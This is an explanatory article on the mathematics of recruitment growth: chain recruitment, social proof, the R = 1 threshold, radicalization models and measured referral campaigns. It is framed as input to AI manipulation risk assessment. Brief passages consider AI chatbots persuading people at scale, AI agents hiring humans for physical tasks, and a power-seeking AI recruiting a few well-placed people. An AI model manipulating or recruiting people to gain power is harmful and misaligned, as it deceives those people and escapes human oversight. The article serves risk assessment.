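# Can recruits who recruit others, and social proof, make recruitment grow faster than linearly?

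## What it would mean for recruitment to grow faster than linearly

Recruitment means persuading people to take part in a cause, a scheme or an organisation. Churches, political parties, armies, sales networks and fraudsters all recruit, and software can now recruit too, because chatbots can hold long conversations with strangers. A recruit is someone who has joined and does at least some of what the recruiter wants, so merely agreeing with the recruiter's message is not enough.

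The simplest forecast of a campaign's yield multiplies the number of contacts by the success rate. A recruiter who holds 10,000 conversations and wins over 1% of the people gets 100 recruits, and one who holds 20,000 at the same rate gets 200. This growth is linear, meaning that a graph of recruits against contacts is a straight line through zero. Direct recruitment is when the original recruiter wins people over through its own contacts. Greater persuasive skill makes the line steeper but doesn't bend it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. A gain like that would raise the yield of every conversation by the same amount.

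### Why AI risk assessors count recruits

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists abilities that would make an AI model too dangerous to release without safeguards. One is "harmful manipulation", which means that the model can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, and that this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Experimenters can test on volunteers whether a model changes beliefs and behaviour, but judging the scale of harm also requires an estimate of how many people it would reach and influence. Google calls the threshold exploratory and argues that it doesn't warrant costly security measures, because this kind of harm develops slowly and societies can defend themselves. Both reasons would be weaker if recruitment sped up over time.

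The available experiments mostly measure the success rate. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to measure how much conversations with an AI model shifted their beliefs and choices. They point out that a low level of harm to each person may amount to large-scale harm across a society. Estimating that larger harm from the harm to each person requires a multiplier, which studies of one-on-one conversations with a model cannot measure.

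Human helpers also matter to AI risk because they can act in the physical world. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a software agent that hires people through online labour platforms gains their physical abilities, such as driving cars or moving objects. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 paid tasks on one such marketplace and found that 99 of them (32.7%) had been submitted through interfaces meant for software. The number of recruits is an incomplete measure of the risk, since a hundred recruits may be a nuisance or a disaster depending on who they are. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, an opinion piece on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI system seeking power might need only a few well-placed people, such as the head of an AI company.

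Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did this multiplication for American voters in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people one dollar to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations. In the researchers' survey experiment, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured some five weeks later, so those conversations would bring in roughly 57,000 votes. A voter with a new opinion is not yet a recruit, but the arithmetic is the same. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that people who click on an advertisement respond as strongly as paid survey participants,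 and the transcripts gave the researchers reason to doubt that.

### What pulls the line down

Even linear growth is optimistic for a large campaign. Friction is anything that lowers the yield of recruitment as a campaign grows, and the first source is the limited number of people who could be recruited at all. The cheapest conversations Chen and colleagues could buy were on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. They cost about $48 per vote, compared with $53 to $74 through Meta. But Prolific had only around 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes, and the campaign would then have to recruit people who cost more and are less willing.

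Dropout reduces the number of existing recruits. In the same experiment, opinion shifted by about 13 points immediately after the conversation, but well over half of that shift had disappeared by the follow-up. Groups lose members in a similar way when people leave at a steady rate. If a recruiter brings in 100 people a month and a tenth of the members leave each month, the group stops growing at 1,000 members, because 100 then leave each month as 100 join.

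Warnings and detection come from outside the campaign. Once newspapers, relatives or the police warn people about it, a success rate of 1% may fall to 0.5%, so that the next 10,000 conversations yield 50 recruits where the first 10,000 yielded 100. Detection can end the campaign if a platform closes the accounts or a court shuts down the organisation. How much the recruiter gains in the meantime depends on the response latency, the time between detection and effective action. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* disputes the view that societies differ from software here because people notice strange happenings and push back, whereas an unpatched computer stays vulnerable to the same attack. The last friction appears only when recruits do the recruiting. The message may change as it passes from person to person, so that later recruits join something other than what the original recruiter had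 in mind.

### Forces in the other direction

Chain recruitment happens when recruits bring in further recruits. For example, a choirmaster recruits a woman, who persuades her neighbour to join, and the neighbour later brings a colleague. The choirmaster has gained three singers from one contact. The length of such chains depends on R, the average number of new recruits that one recruit brings in while active, and above all on whether R exceeds one.

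Social proof means that people are more willing to take part in something when they see others taking part. Tourists choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants tend to pick the one with people in it. The diners' presence makes the place look safe and normal, even if they never speak to anyone outside.

A network effect occurs when membership becomes more valuable to each member as the number of members rises. A messaging app is useless to its first user but becomes valuable once most of that user's friends have it. Network effects and social proof are easy to confuse because both get stronger as the crowd grows. But the app becomes more useful as people join, while the food in the full restaurant may be no better than the food next door.

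### Faster than linear in what?

"Superlinear" recruitment grows more than in proportion to some other quantity, which has to be specified. Recruitment is superlinear in effort if twice the contacts bring more than twice the recruits. It is superlinear in time if the same number of contacts each month brings in more people than the month before. It is superlinear in group size if each new member raises the next person's chance of joining, or raises the value of belonging for everyone.

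A campaign can have some of these properties without the others. The table below shows five imaginary campaigns over three months. In the first, 1% of the people the recruiter contacts join, and no one joins any other way. In the second, each recruit also brings in two others in the month after joining and then stops. The third takes place in a city of 500,000, where the recruiter contacts people at random and they join only if it reaches them twice in the same month. In the fourth and fifth, the chance that a contacted person wants to join starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point for every 100 members, but the fourth group admits only 100 people a month.

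| Campaign | New recruits in months 1, 2 and 3 | Total at 10,000 contacts a month | Total at 20,000 contacts a month | Chance that a contacted person wants to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recruitment only | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 600 | constant |
| Chain recruitment | 100, 300, 700 | 1,100 | 2,200 | constant |
| Two contacts needed | about 100 each month | about 300 | about 1,200 | constant |
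| Social proof, limited places | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 300 | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| Social proof, unlimited places | 100, 200, 400 | 700 | 2,600 | 1%, 2%, 4% |

*New recruits and chances are for 10,000 contacts a month.*

Chain recruitment accelerates over time, but doubling the recruiter's contacts only doubles the total number of recruits. This is because each extra starting person founds a cascade, the whole tree of recruits who descend from that person, and the extra cascades are no larger on average than the others. The pattern reverses where people need two contacts before they join. Doubling the effort doubles the chance of a first contact and of a second, which produces about four times as many recruits, but the number who join each month stays the same. The group with limited places keeps becoming more attractive but doesn't grow any faster as a result. Only unrestricted social proof is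 superlinear in all three senses.

The value of belonging to a group can grow faster than linearly with its size, even if the flow of recruits doesn't change. Among 100 members there are 4,950 possible pairs who might help or trade with each other, and among 200 there are 19,900, about four times as many. That extra value can speed up growth only if outsiders notice it and can act on it. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) models a similar link for cities, where some outputs rise more than proportionally with population. If such an output drives a city's growth, the population in the model heads towards infinity at a definite date. According to the paper, the growth of real cities is more complex than the equation.

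Recruitment can also accelerate over time simply because the recruiter makes more effort, which is not superlinear growth. A recruiter that holds 10,000 conversations in January, 20,000 in February and 40,000 in March, and recruits 1% of the people it talks to, will gain 100, 200 and then 400 recruits. The definition requires steady effort to exclude such cases. This matters especially for software, which can add conversations far more cheaply than a human organisation can add canvassers.

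### Four shapes of growth

People often say "exponential" when they mean "fast". The types of curve are easier to tell apart with a single equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses to study AI systems that help to build better AI systems. Written for a group with N members, it is

dN/dt = k·N^r

The left side is the number of people joining per unit of time, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly current size affects further growth. When r is zero, size has no effect and growth is linear. When r is between zero and one, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential; for example, r = ½ gives quadratic growth, a form of polynomial growth. When r is one, growth is exponential. When r is above one, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve approaches infinity at a finite date.

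Suppose three groups each have 100 members at the end of the first month. By the end of the twelfth, a group that adds 100 members a month has 1,200, one that grows with the square of time has 14,400, and one that doubles every month has 204,800. Stopping recruitment a month earlier would have prevented 100 of the linear group's 1,200 recruits and half of the doubling group's. Sixteen more doublings would take that group past the population of the world, so its growth must slow well before then as it runs out of potential recruits. But exponential growth can also be very slow. A group of 100 that grows by 1% a month has 113 members after a year, and it would need about 54 years to overtake a group that started with no members and added 100 every month.

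Doubling times distinguish types of growth better than steepness does. They lengthen in linear and polynomial growth, stay constant in exponential growth and shrink in hyperbolic growth. If a group takes six months to double, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into twelve months. Yet for the first few months, that group would grow more slowly than one that doubles every month.

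Epidemics, the usual analogy for anything that spreads from person to person, often grow more slowly than exponentially. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease*, fitted the same equation to the early phase of 20 outbreaks, with the exponent restricted to values between zero and one. The exponent was 0.98, close to exponential growth, for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, about 0.5 for AIDS in Japan and 0.14 for a local Ebola outbreak in Liberia. The average was 0.61, though most of the individual estimates were quite uncertain. Viboud and colleagues suggest that clustered contacts, changes in behaviour and early interventions slow outbreaks down. All three have counterparts in recruitment, since friends of recruits tend to know the same people, and the public and the authorities react. The West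 African Ebola epidemic of 2013–15 looked exponential as a whole, although its local outbreaks, which started at different times, each grew more slowly. A rising national total is therefore weak evidence about what happens in any one community.

At the other extreme, *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) describes asset prices that rise faster than exponentially because rising prices attract buyers, whose demand raises prices further. In their account, such growth cannot last and ends in a crash or a substantial correction. Ord also treats the vertical line, the date when the curve would reach infinity, as a sign that the model must fail before then. He adds that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time, here the average delay between when a person joins and when their recruits join, shrinks rapidly towards zero. People need time to be convinced and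 to find others to convince, so a hyperbola could describe human recruitment for a while at most. But Ord also identifies curves that eventually grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, so a lower limit on generation time does not by itself rule out growth faster than exponential.

The number of people who join each month is the number of contacts times the success rate. If members make the contacts, contacts grow in proportion to N, and r in the equation is one. If the recruiter makes a fixed number of contacts but social proof raises the success rate in proportion to N, r is again one. In this simple form, then, either force alone produces no more than exponential growth. If both happen together, the two factors multiply, r is two, and growth is hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth could not last long, because a success rate of 1% can double only six times before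 the next doubling would take it past 100%.

Recruitment in real groups doesn't follow these proportions exactly. For chain recruitment, social proof and network effects, we need to establish in what sense each makes recruitment grow faster than linearly, and how strong it must be to outweigh a shrinking pool of potential recruits, dropout, warnings, detection and a message that changes as it spreads.

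## Recruits per recruit and the threshold at one

Chain recruitment is the easiest of the three forces to put into numbers, because its strength comes down to R, the average number of recruits per recruit. R has three factors:

R = share of recruits who recruit at all × number of people each of them approaches × success rate per approach

If 200 of a group of 1,000 recruits try to recruit, each approaches 15 people, and 4% of those people join, the group gains 120 recruits and R is 0.12. At a success rate of 1%, every recruit would need to approach 100 people for R to reach one. If only one in five tried to recruit, each of those would need to approach 500. Recruits may do better than 1% with friends and relatives, but they have fewer of them to approach.

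*Information diffusion epidemics in social networks* (2007) uses a similar product for email marketing. It defines R as the share of recipients who forward the message, times the average number of referrals each forwarder sends. The formula has no success rate because everyone who receives the message counts.

The factors can also move together. *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011) reports that in markets where a larger share of people forwarded a message, those who forwarded it also sent it to more people. On the line fitted to those markets, doubling the share of forwarders from 8% to 16% would more than triple R, from 0.22 to 0.74. R would reach one when about 19% of people forwarded the message to 5.3 others each, which did not happen in any of the campaigns. If recruits behave similarly, a change that makes them keener could raise R by a larger proportion than it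 raises any one factor.

R should be calculated from people who joined through another recruit, because they can differ from direct recruits. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, describe one such difference for infections, which are more likely to reach people with many acquaintances. Suppose half of a population has two acquaintances and half has ten. A direct recruit picked at random has six acquaintances to approach on average, while a person who joins through an acquaintance has an average of 7.7 others left to approach. With a success rate of 15%, direct recruits would bring in 0.9 people each and later recruits 1.15, so a trial that followed only direct recruits would wrongly put R below one. Alexander and Day leave out clustering, however, and in real social circles some of those 7.7 people would already have heard from somebody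 else.

### Below one: a fixed multiplier

Recruitment is subcritical when R is below one. Each generation, meaning all the recruits at the same number of steps from the original recruiter, is then smaller on average than the one before, and every chain eventually dies out. If the recruiter wins N direct recruits, they bring in N·R people, who bring in N·R², and the total is

N + N·R + N·R² + … = N/(1 − R)

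Harvard Business Review's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007) gives the example of an advertiser who reaches 10,000 people with a message whose R is 0.5. Those people pass it to 5,000 others, who pass it to 2,500, and so on until the message has reached 20,000 people in total. With an R of 0.9, the total would be 100,000.

At either value, twice as many direct recruits produce twice the total. Subcritical chains, like greater persuasive skill, therefore increase the number of recruits per contact, but total recruits still grow linearly with contacts. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in a longer paper also called *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, advise most big companies to combine viral spread with traditional advertising, which supplies a large starting audience, rather than rely on viral spread. A recruiter who can hold very many conversations is in a similar position, since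 chains can multiply a large number of direct recruits even if the chains die out.

The closer R is to one, the more a small increase in R raises the multiplier. Raising R from 0.1 to 0.2 adds an eighth to the total, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total.

A subcritical campaign can also look as though it is growing exponentially. Suppose a recruiter wins 100 people directly every month, R is 0.9, and each recruit's own recruits join a month later. The group gains 100 people in the first month, 190 in the second, 271 in the third and 718 in the twelfth. But the monthly gain rises by less each time (by 90, then 81, then 73) and levels off at 1,000. The group therefore grows faster than linearly during the first year or two and linearly after that.

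Epidemiologists use the same formula. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, studied monkeypox in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, where between 1980 and 1984 people caught the virus from animals and sometimes passed it on. If the average chain contains 1/(1 − R) cases, then R equals the fraction of all cases that came from another person. They estimated R at 0.30. Likewise, if 30% of a group's members joined through another member, and its chains have run their course, R was about 0.3 and chains added 43% to the number recruited directly. The method fails for a group that is still growing, where the fraction may be close to 100% whether R is 0.99 or 2. It also overestimates R when investigators miss the small chains and fully trace the large ones, which is a risk in studying only movements that became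 famous.

### Above one: doubling

When R is above one, recruitment is supercritical. Counting the starting person as generation zero, there are on average R^k recruits in generation k, so each generation is larger than the last. The number of generations needed for a doubling is the k at which R^k equals two. Multiplying it by the generation time g gives

doubling time = g · ln 2 / ln R

With an R of 1.2, the size of a generation doubles every 3.8 generations. If a generation takes a week, the newest generation after a year is about 13,000 times the size of the original. If a generation takes six months, doubling takes about 23 months, and the newest generation after a year is only 1.44 times the size of the original. So R determines whether recruitment can sustain itself, but the speed of growth also depends on the generation time. A sect with an R of 2 and a generation time of five years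 would double every five years, far more slowly than an online group with an R of 1.2 and a generation time of a week.

When each recruit brings in more than one other on average, chain recruitment grows faster than linearly over time, but the total at any given date is still only proportional to effort. Starting early becomes more valuable, because a direct recruit who joins one doubling time before another will, on average, have twice as many descendants by the same date.

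### Chains that die by chance

A chain can die out even when the average is above one. The first recruit may bring in nobody, or one person who then brings in nobody. A Poisson distribution describes how many people each recruit brings in if recruits make many independent approaches, each with a small chance of success. Under this distribution, 22% of recruits bring in no one when R is 1.5.

The total risk is larger, because a chain can also end later. Let q be the chance that a chain starting from one person dies out. If that person brings in k recruits, the chain ends only if all k of their chains end, which has probability q^k. Averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives

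q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For an R of 1.5, the solution is 0.417, so the chain dies out about 42% of the time. The equation also always has the solution q = 1, but Alexander and Day explain that the smallest non-negative solution is the probability of extinction. When R is one or less, that solution is one, so extinction is certain.

| R | Total recruits from 100 direct recruits | Generations per doubling | Chance that a chain from one person dies out |
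|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | none | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | none | 100% |
| 1.2 | no fixed limit | 3.8 | 69% |
| 1.5 | no fixed limit | 1.7 | 42% |
| 2 | no fixed limit | 1.0 | 20% |

*The totals for R below one are averages, and the chances assume Poisson-distributed recruiting.*

Chance matters much less to a campaign with many direct recruits. If ten people each start a chain with an R of 1.5, the probability that all ten chains die out is about 1 in 6,000. This assumes the chains fail independently, but a scandal or a police raid could end all ten at once.

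### When a few people do most of the recruiting

The Poisson distribution probably understates how much people vary in the number they recruit. In the marketing data behind *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2011), people who forwarded a message sent it to 2.96 others on average. The standard deviation was 7.47, more than four times that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean, and one person sent 72 recommendations. Infections can be just as uneven. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* reports that around 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of transmission.

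If R stays at 1.5 but recruiting is uneven, with one recruit in ten bringing in 15 people and the other nine bringing in nobody, a chain started by one person dies out about 94% of the time, compared with 42% under Poisson recruiting. Nine chains in ten end immediately because the first person recruits nobody. If the first person recruits 15, each of those recruits could also be prolific, and the chain has a 61% chance of surviving. Because the average is the same, the rarer surviving chains have to be larger. A campaign like this might fail many times and then grow rapidly without apparent warning.

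Unevenness has a similar effect when R is below one. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith show that, for a given R, it produces more isolated cases and more large chains, but fewer mid-sized ones. In their monkeypox data, 84 of 125 clusters consisted of a single case, and the largest had six. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* also notes that large outbreaks can occur when R is below one. A single large cascade is therefore poor evidence that R for recruitment has risen above one. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith warn that health authorities who assume even transmission will raise false alarms about chains that are unusual only under that assumption, and people who monitor recruitment could make the same mistake.

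R alone does not show any of this, as *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) points out using the example of SARS. It also does not show how much depends on a few individuals. In the imaginary group above, stopping a third of the prolific recruiters, or one in thirty of all recruits, would bring R from 1.5 down to one. Stopping recruits at random would have to reach ten times as many people to have the same effect.

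### Does "recruits recruit" imply exponential growth?

People sometimes argue that because recruits can recruit others, a movement that gets started will grow exponentially. Several premises are missing from that argument. Written out, it runs:

1. Some recruits bring in others.
2. On average, each recruit brings in more than one.
3. That average stays the same from one generation to the next.
4. The generation time stays the same.
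5. Therefore the group grows exponentially.

Recruits who have brought in a friend are easy to find, but they show only that R is greater than zero. Even if a rule required every member to bring in one person, and everyone obeyed it exactly once, R would be only one. A group that started with 100 members would then add 100 per generation, which is linear growth.

R usually does not exceed one. Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral* summarises a study of six domains in which people could adopt something independently or after someone they knew. Only 1% to 6% of adoptions were more than one step away from an independent adopter. If R were constant, that share would equal R², which implies an R of roughly 0.1 to 0.25. These figures don't settle whether R exceeds one for churches or armed groups, because adopting something online usually takes less commitment than joining an organisation,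 and online adopters have less reason to persuade others. Direct measurements of R in other settings also vary a good deal. Still, the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that a particular campaign has an R above one.

Even if R starts above one, it may fall below one as the pool of potential recruits shrinks, recruits lose enthusiasm, and members of the same circle approach the same people. If R starts at 1.2 and falls by only 5% with each generation, it drops below one in the fifth. With a starting group of 100, generation size would peak at about 152 people and then decline. The first three or four generations would be hard to tell from the start of exponential growth.

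A longer generation time slows growth even if R holds steady. Suppose R is 2, and the first doubling takes one month, the second two months, the third three, and so on. Ten doublings then take 55 months instead of ten, so growth is slower than exponential even though each recruit still brings in two others. This could happen if the first recruits persuade people they see every day and later ones have to find strangers.

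### A model of radicalization

More detailed mathematical models of recruitment borrow from the study of infectious disease. *A Bare-Bones Mathematical Model of Radicalization* (McCluskey and Santoprete, 2017) compares the spread of an extremist ideology to tuberculosis, which some people carry without being able to pass it on. The model divides the people at risk into three groups: susceptibles, who have not adopted the ideology; extremists, who commit violence; and recruiters, who win others over. The recruitment rate is proportional to the number of susceptibles times the number of recruiters. New members become either extremists or recruiters and can later switch roles. Members leave when they die naturally or when the authorities capture or kill them.

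The reproduction number at the outset, before the ideology has used up any of the pool, is

R₀ = (Λ/μ) · β · [c_E + q_R(μ + d_E)] / [(μ + d_E + c_E)(μ + d_R + c_R) − c_E·c_R]

Here Λ is the rate at which new susceptibles appear and μ is the natural death rate, so Λ/μ is the size of the pool when nobody has joined. β is the strength of recruitment, and q_R is the share of new members who become recruiters straight away. Capture and killing remove extremists at rate d_E and recruiters at rate d_R. Extremists turn into recruiters at rate c_E, and recruiters turn into extremists at rate c_R.

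If nobody switches roles, the formula shrinks to something more familiar:

R₀ = q_R × β(Λ/μ) × 1/(μ + d_R)

In this simpler formula, R₀ is the share of recruits who become recruiters, times the number of people each recruits per year, times the number of years they remain active. For example, if one member in five becomes a recruiter, recruits two people a year and stays active for four years, R₀ is 1.6. If the police cut those four years to two, R₀ falls to 0.8 and the ideology dies out. The simpler formula does not contain the rate at which the authorities remove extremists, so in the full model, capturing fighters lowers R₀ only because some of them would have become recruiters later.

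McCluskey and Santoprete prove that, in their model, the ideology disappears if R₀ is one or less and becomes endemic if it is greater. Recruitment reduces the pool of susceptibles until each recruit only replaces himself, which happens when the pool has shrunk to 1/R₀ of its original size, or 62.5% when R₀ is 1.6. Exponential growth is therefore only an early phase, even in a model designed around recruiters. The equations also treat people as a smooth quantity, so they leave out the chance extinction that ends many real chains of recruitment.

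The same paper considers two ideologies that compete for the same pool of recruits. The one with the higher reproduction number drives out the other, even if both could have survived alone, which suggests that a popular moderate movement might protect people from an extreme one. But if followers of the moderate movement can convert to the extreme one, the extreme ideology can persist even with a reproduction number below one, at which it would die out if it recruited only from the uncommitted. An R measured among the general public could therefore be misleading for a small sect that recruits inside a large movement.

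Later versions add responses to extremism. Santoprete and Xu (2018), in *Global stability in a mathematical model of de-radicalization*, include a compartment for people in treatment, and *Countering Violent Extremism* (2019) adds one for people whom prevention programmes have "vaccinated" against the ideology. Both models again have a threshold at one. However, a value below one does not rule out temporary growth. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, describe an earlier model in which a small group of fanatics can grow large before eventually vanishing.

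Researchers have fitted few of these models to data. McCluskey and Santoprete prove their results mathematically and estimate no parameters from a real movement. *Countering Violent Extremism* acknowledges a lack of empirical data on the programmes it models. Chuang and D'Orsogna's review lists some exceptions among related models. Researchers used demographic and electoral data to study support for separatist groups in the Basque Country over 35 years, and used repeated surveys from 2002 onwards to calibrate a model of the German far right. Another team followed visitors to ten violent extremist forums for four years. But votes and survey answers measure sympathy more directly than recruitment, and they don't record who persuaded whom.

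Chuang and D'Orsogna attribute the shortage of data to the secrecy of terrorist organisations and the difficulty of running controlled tests. The shortage matters most when R is near one, because a small error can then change the forecast from recruitment chains that die out to chains that keep growing. If each of the three factors in R could be 20% higher or lower than estimated, a central estimate of 1 would be compatible with values from about 0.5 to about 1.7. At 0.5, chains bring the total to twice the number recruited directly and then stop. At 1.7, each generation is 1.7 times the size of the last.

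## How many people recruits bring in when it is measured

Marketers can measure R much more directly than researchers who study extremists, because a link in an email can carry a code that identifies the sender. If everyone who clicks gets a new link to pass on, the organiser can reconstruct who brought in whom. Watts and colleagues report on campaigns that used ForwardTrack, software that tracked referrals this way and showed participants on a map how many friends, and friends of friends, had followed them.

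Three of the campaigns used the same software but otherwise had little in common. A father whose son died in the Columbine school shooting started a gun-control petition. The makers of Tide promoted a detergent for cold water. The cable channel Oxygen promised to give victims of Hurricane Katrina one dollar for every person who took part, up to $25,000. Each campaign reached a large first generation directly, and tracked links recorded the later generations.

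| Generation | Gun-control petition | Katrina appeal | Tide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,582 | 7,064 | 960,954 |
| 2 | 10,698 (0.47) | 5,298 (0.75) | 34,679 (0.04) |
| 3 | 6,979 (0.65) | 4,087 (0.77) | 4,846 (0.14) |
| 4 | 4,798 (0.69) | 3,533 (0.86) | 913 (0.19) |
| 5 | 9,115 (with all later ones) | 2,403 (0.68) | 188 (0.21) |
| 6 | – | 2,374 (0.99) | 38 (0.20) |
| 7 | – | 2,039 (0.86) | 12 (0.32) |
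| 8 | – | 1,431 (0.70) | 3 (0.25) |
| 9 to 17 | – | 2,379 | – |
| Total | 54,172 | 30,608 | 1,001,633 |
| Reported R | 0.583 | 0.769 | 0.041 |

*Counts and R from Watts and colleagues. The figures in brackets divide each generation by the one before.*

Chains of recruits more than quadrupled the reach of the Katrina appeal and more than doubled that of the petition, but added only 4% to Tide's. Even so, every ratio in the table is below one. The Katrina appeal came closest to one when 2,403 people in the fifth generation brought in 2,374 in the sixth. R was about 19 times as high for the Katrina appeal as for Tide, so a tool that makes sharing easy does little if people don't want to share. Part of the gap may have arisen because Tide's large mailing lists overloaded the servers.

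In the petition and the Tide campaign, people who came through a friend recruited more than people the organisation had reached directly. People in the petition's first generation brought in an average of 0.47 others each, and those in the third brought in 0.69. A forecast from the first step alone would have put the petition's total at about 43,000, roughly 11,000 too low. This is presumably because friends pick out the people most likely to care, which an organisation can't do with a mailing list.

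The Katrina appeal faded after the seventh generation. By then nearly 27,000 people had taken part, so later participants may have added nothing to a donation capped at $25,000. Their friends may also have already heard about the appeal. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they give the order of recruitment but no dates.

### Why a finished tree always averages below one

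The reported values of R in the table come from the same shortcut as the monkeypox estimate, the share of people who joined through someone else. This share is also the average number of recruits per member, and it has an awkward property. In a cascade that starts with one person and reaches 100, there are 99 links, because everyone except the first person has exactly one recruiter. The average is therefore 0.99. With several starting people it is

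average recruits per member = 1 − (starting people / all members)

The average number of people recruited per member is below one for any group, however fast it grew. If each recruit brings in exactly two others for ten generations and the organiser then closes the campaign, the cascade has 2,047 members and 2,046 links. The average is therefore 0.9995, although each generation was twice the size of the one before, because the last 1,024 people have recruited nobody. Finding out whether a chain was subcritical requires comparing successive generations, as the table does.

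Even after the chains have died out, the shortcut is a fair estimate of R only if all members recruit at about the same rate. It works well for the Katrina appeal, where people who joined through a friend brought in 0.77 others on average, the same as the reported figure. For Tide, the shortcut gives 0.04, but people who joined through a friend brought in 0.15 others on average.

The newsletter experiment shows an error in the opposite direction. An IT company ran identical campaigns in eleven European markets, in which people recommended its online newsletter to friends and colleagues. *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* describes the incentive, a draw in which the sender and recipient of the winning recommendation would each get a laptop. A recommendation counted only if the recipient clicked its link, and people could take part without subscribing. The campaigns reached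 31,183 people in 7,188 separate cascades, the largest with 146 members.

The shortcut gives an average of 0.77, the same as for the Katrina appeal. But people who received the message from someone else passed it to only 0.25 others on average, because only about one in twelve forwarded it, to an average of 2.96 people each. By country, this average ranged from 0.15 in France to 0.40 in Spain. The shortcut overestimates it because the experiment counted people as starting people only if they had sent at least one recommendation. They sent 2.51 each on average, and the calculation leaves out everyone who saw the advertisement and ignored it.

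### Paying for the recruits of recruits

In 2009 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places around the United States and challenged teams to find them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in just under nine hours. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, explain how the team attracted helpers. The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. Whoever found the balloon would get $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder $1,000, that person's recruiter $500, and so on. Because each payment was half the one before, the total could not exceed $4,000, however long the chain.

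A finder's fee alone would give people a reason to keep quiet, since every newcomer is a competitor. Suppose one of three searchers is sure to find a balloon, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. Each can expect $667. If one of them recruits a friend, there are four searchers, and the recruiter can expect $500 from her own search plus $250 from her friend's. The other two can expect $500 each. If a second person recruits a friend, his expectation rises from $500 to $600, while hers falls from $750 to $600. Recruiting is the better choice whatever the others do, although both recruiters end up with less than if neither had recruited. Pickard and colleagues prove that recruiting everyone you know remains a best response in larger groups, provided that everyone else does the same and nobody's tree contains more than half of all the searchers.

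The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. They formed 845 trees, the largest with 602 members and the deepest with 14 levels. The paper gives an average of 0.80 recruits per person, or 0.93 excluding one-person trees. The problem with finished trees affects both figures. Because 845 of the roughly 4,400 people started trees, the average has to be about 0.81, whether recruitment was doubling or dying out. The 0.93 means only that the trees with at least one recruit had about 14 members on average.

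Pickard and colleagues compare their result favourably with the newsletter experiment, in which they say each spreader caused only 0.26 people to sign up. But *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks*, the first report on the newsletter, gives 0.26 as the number of new recipients per recipient, leaving out the initial participants, whom the balloon figure includes. Calculated the same way as the balloon figure, the newsletter's figure is 0.77, compared with 0.93 for the balloon team. The balloon team still did better, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

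Counts of recruits in each generation would help show whether R exceeded one during those 36 hours. Pickard and colleagues plot how deep the trees went but do not give these counts. Even the counts might not be enough, because the contest ended while people were still recruiting. Someone who joined an hour before the last balloon was found had little time to bring in anyone, so the last generations would show few recruits whatever R was. The balloon challenge is the one campaign here in which recruitment may have been supercritical for a day or two, but nothing published about it establishes whether it was.

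Other organisers copied the payment rule, with mixed results. Alstott, Madnick and Velu (2013), in *Measuring and Predicting Speed of Social Mobilization*, ran a contest for a castle hotel in northern England, in which teams searched for five knights in British parks. Of the 148 people who founded a team, 97 recruited nobody. In total 1,089 people took part, and 152 of them did all the recruiting, bringing in about six others each. The average delay between a person's registration and that of someone they recruited was 6.7 days, and each generation was slower than the last after the researchers allowed for other influences. At that pace, the month-long registration period left time for about four generations, whereas the balloon team's deepest tree reached 14 levels in three days.

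MIT's Climate CoLab, a website where people propose ways to deal with climate change, offered $1,000 to whoever had referred the winner of its $10,000 grand prize, $500 to that person's referrer, and so on up the chain. In *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019) counted more than 36,000 people who clicked on a referral link and 351 who then became members. Existing members or staff had referred 309 of them directly, and people who had come through the contest referred the other 42, or about one indirect recruit for every seven direct ones. Under the same rule, the balloon hunt team had grown to thousands in a day and a half, so the rule alone cannot explain that success. The balloon hunt also had a deadline a few days away and a task that anyone could do by looking up.

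### Recruitment chains as a research method

Some researchers build recruitment chains to study people who appear on no list, such as people who inject drugs. In respondent-driven sampling, researchers pay each participant for an interview and hand out a few coupons, often three, for the participant to give to acquaintances. They pay the participant again for each acquaintance who comes in with a coupon. With three coupons each, R exceeds one when more than a third of the coupons come back. The limit on coupons prevents a few prolific recruiters from filling the sample with their own friends.

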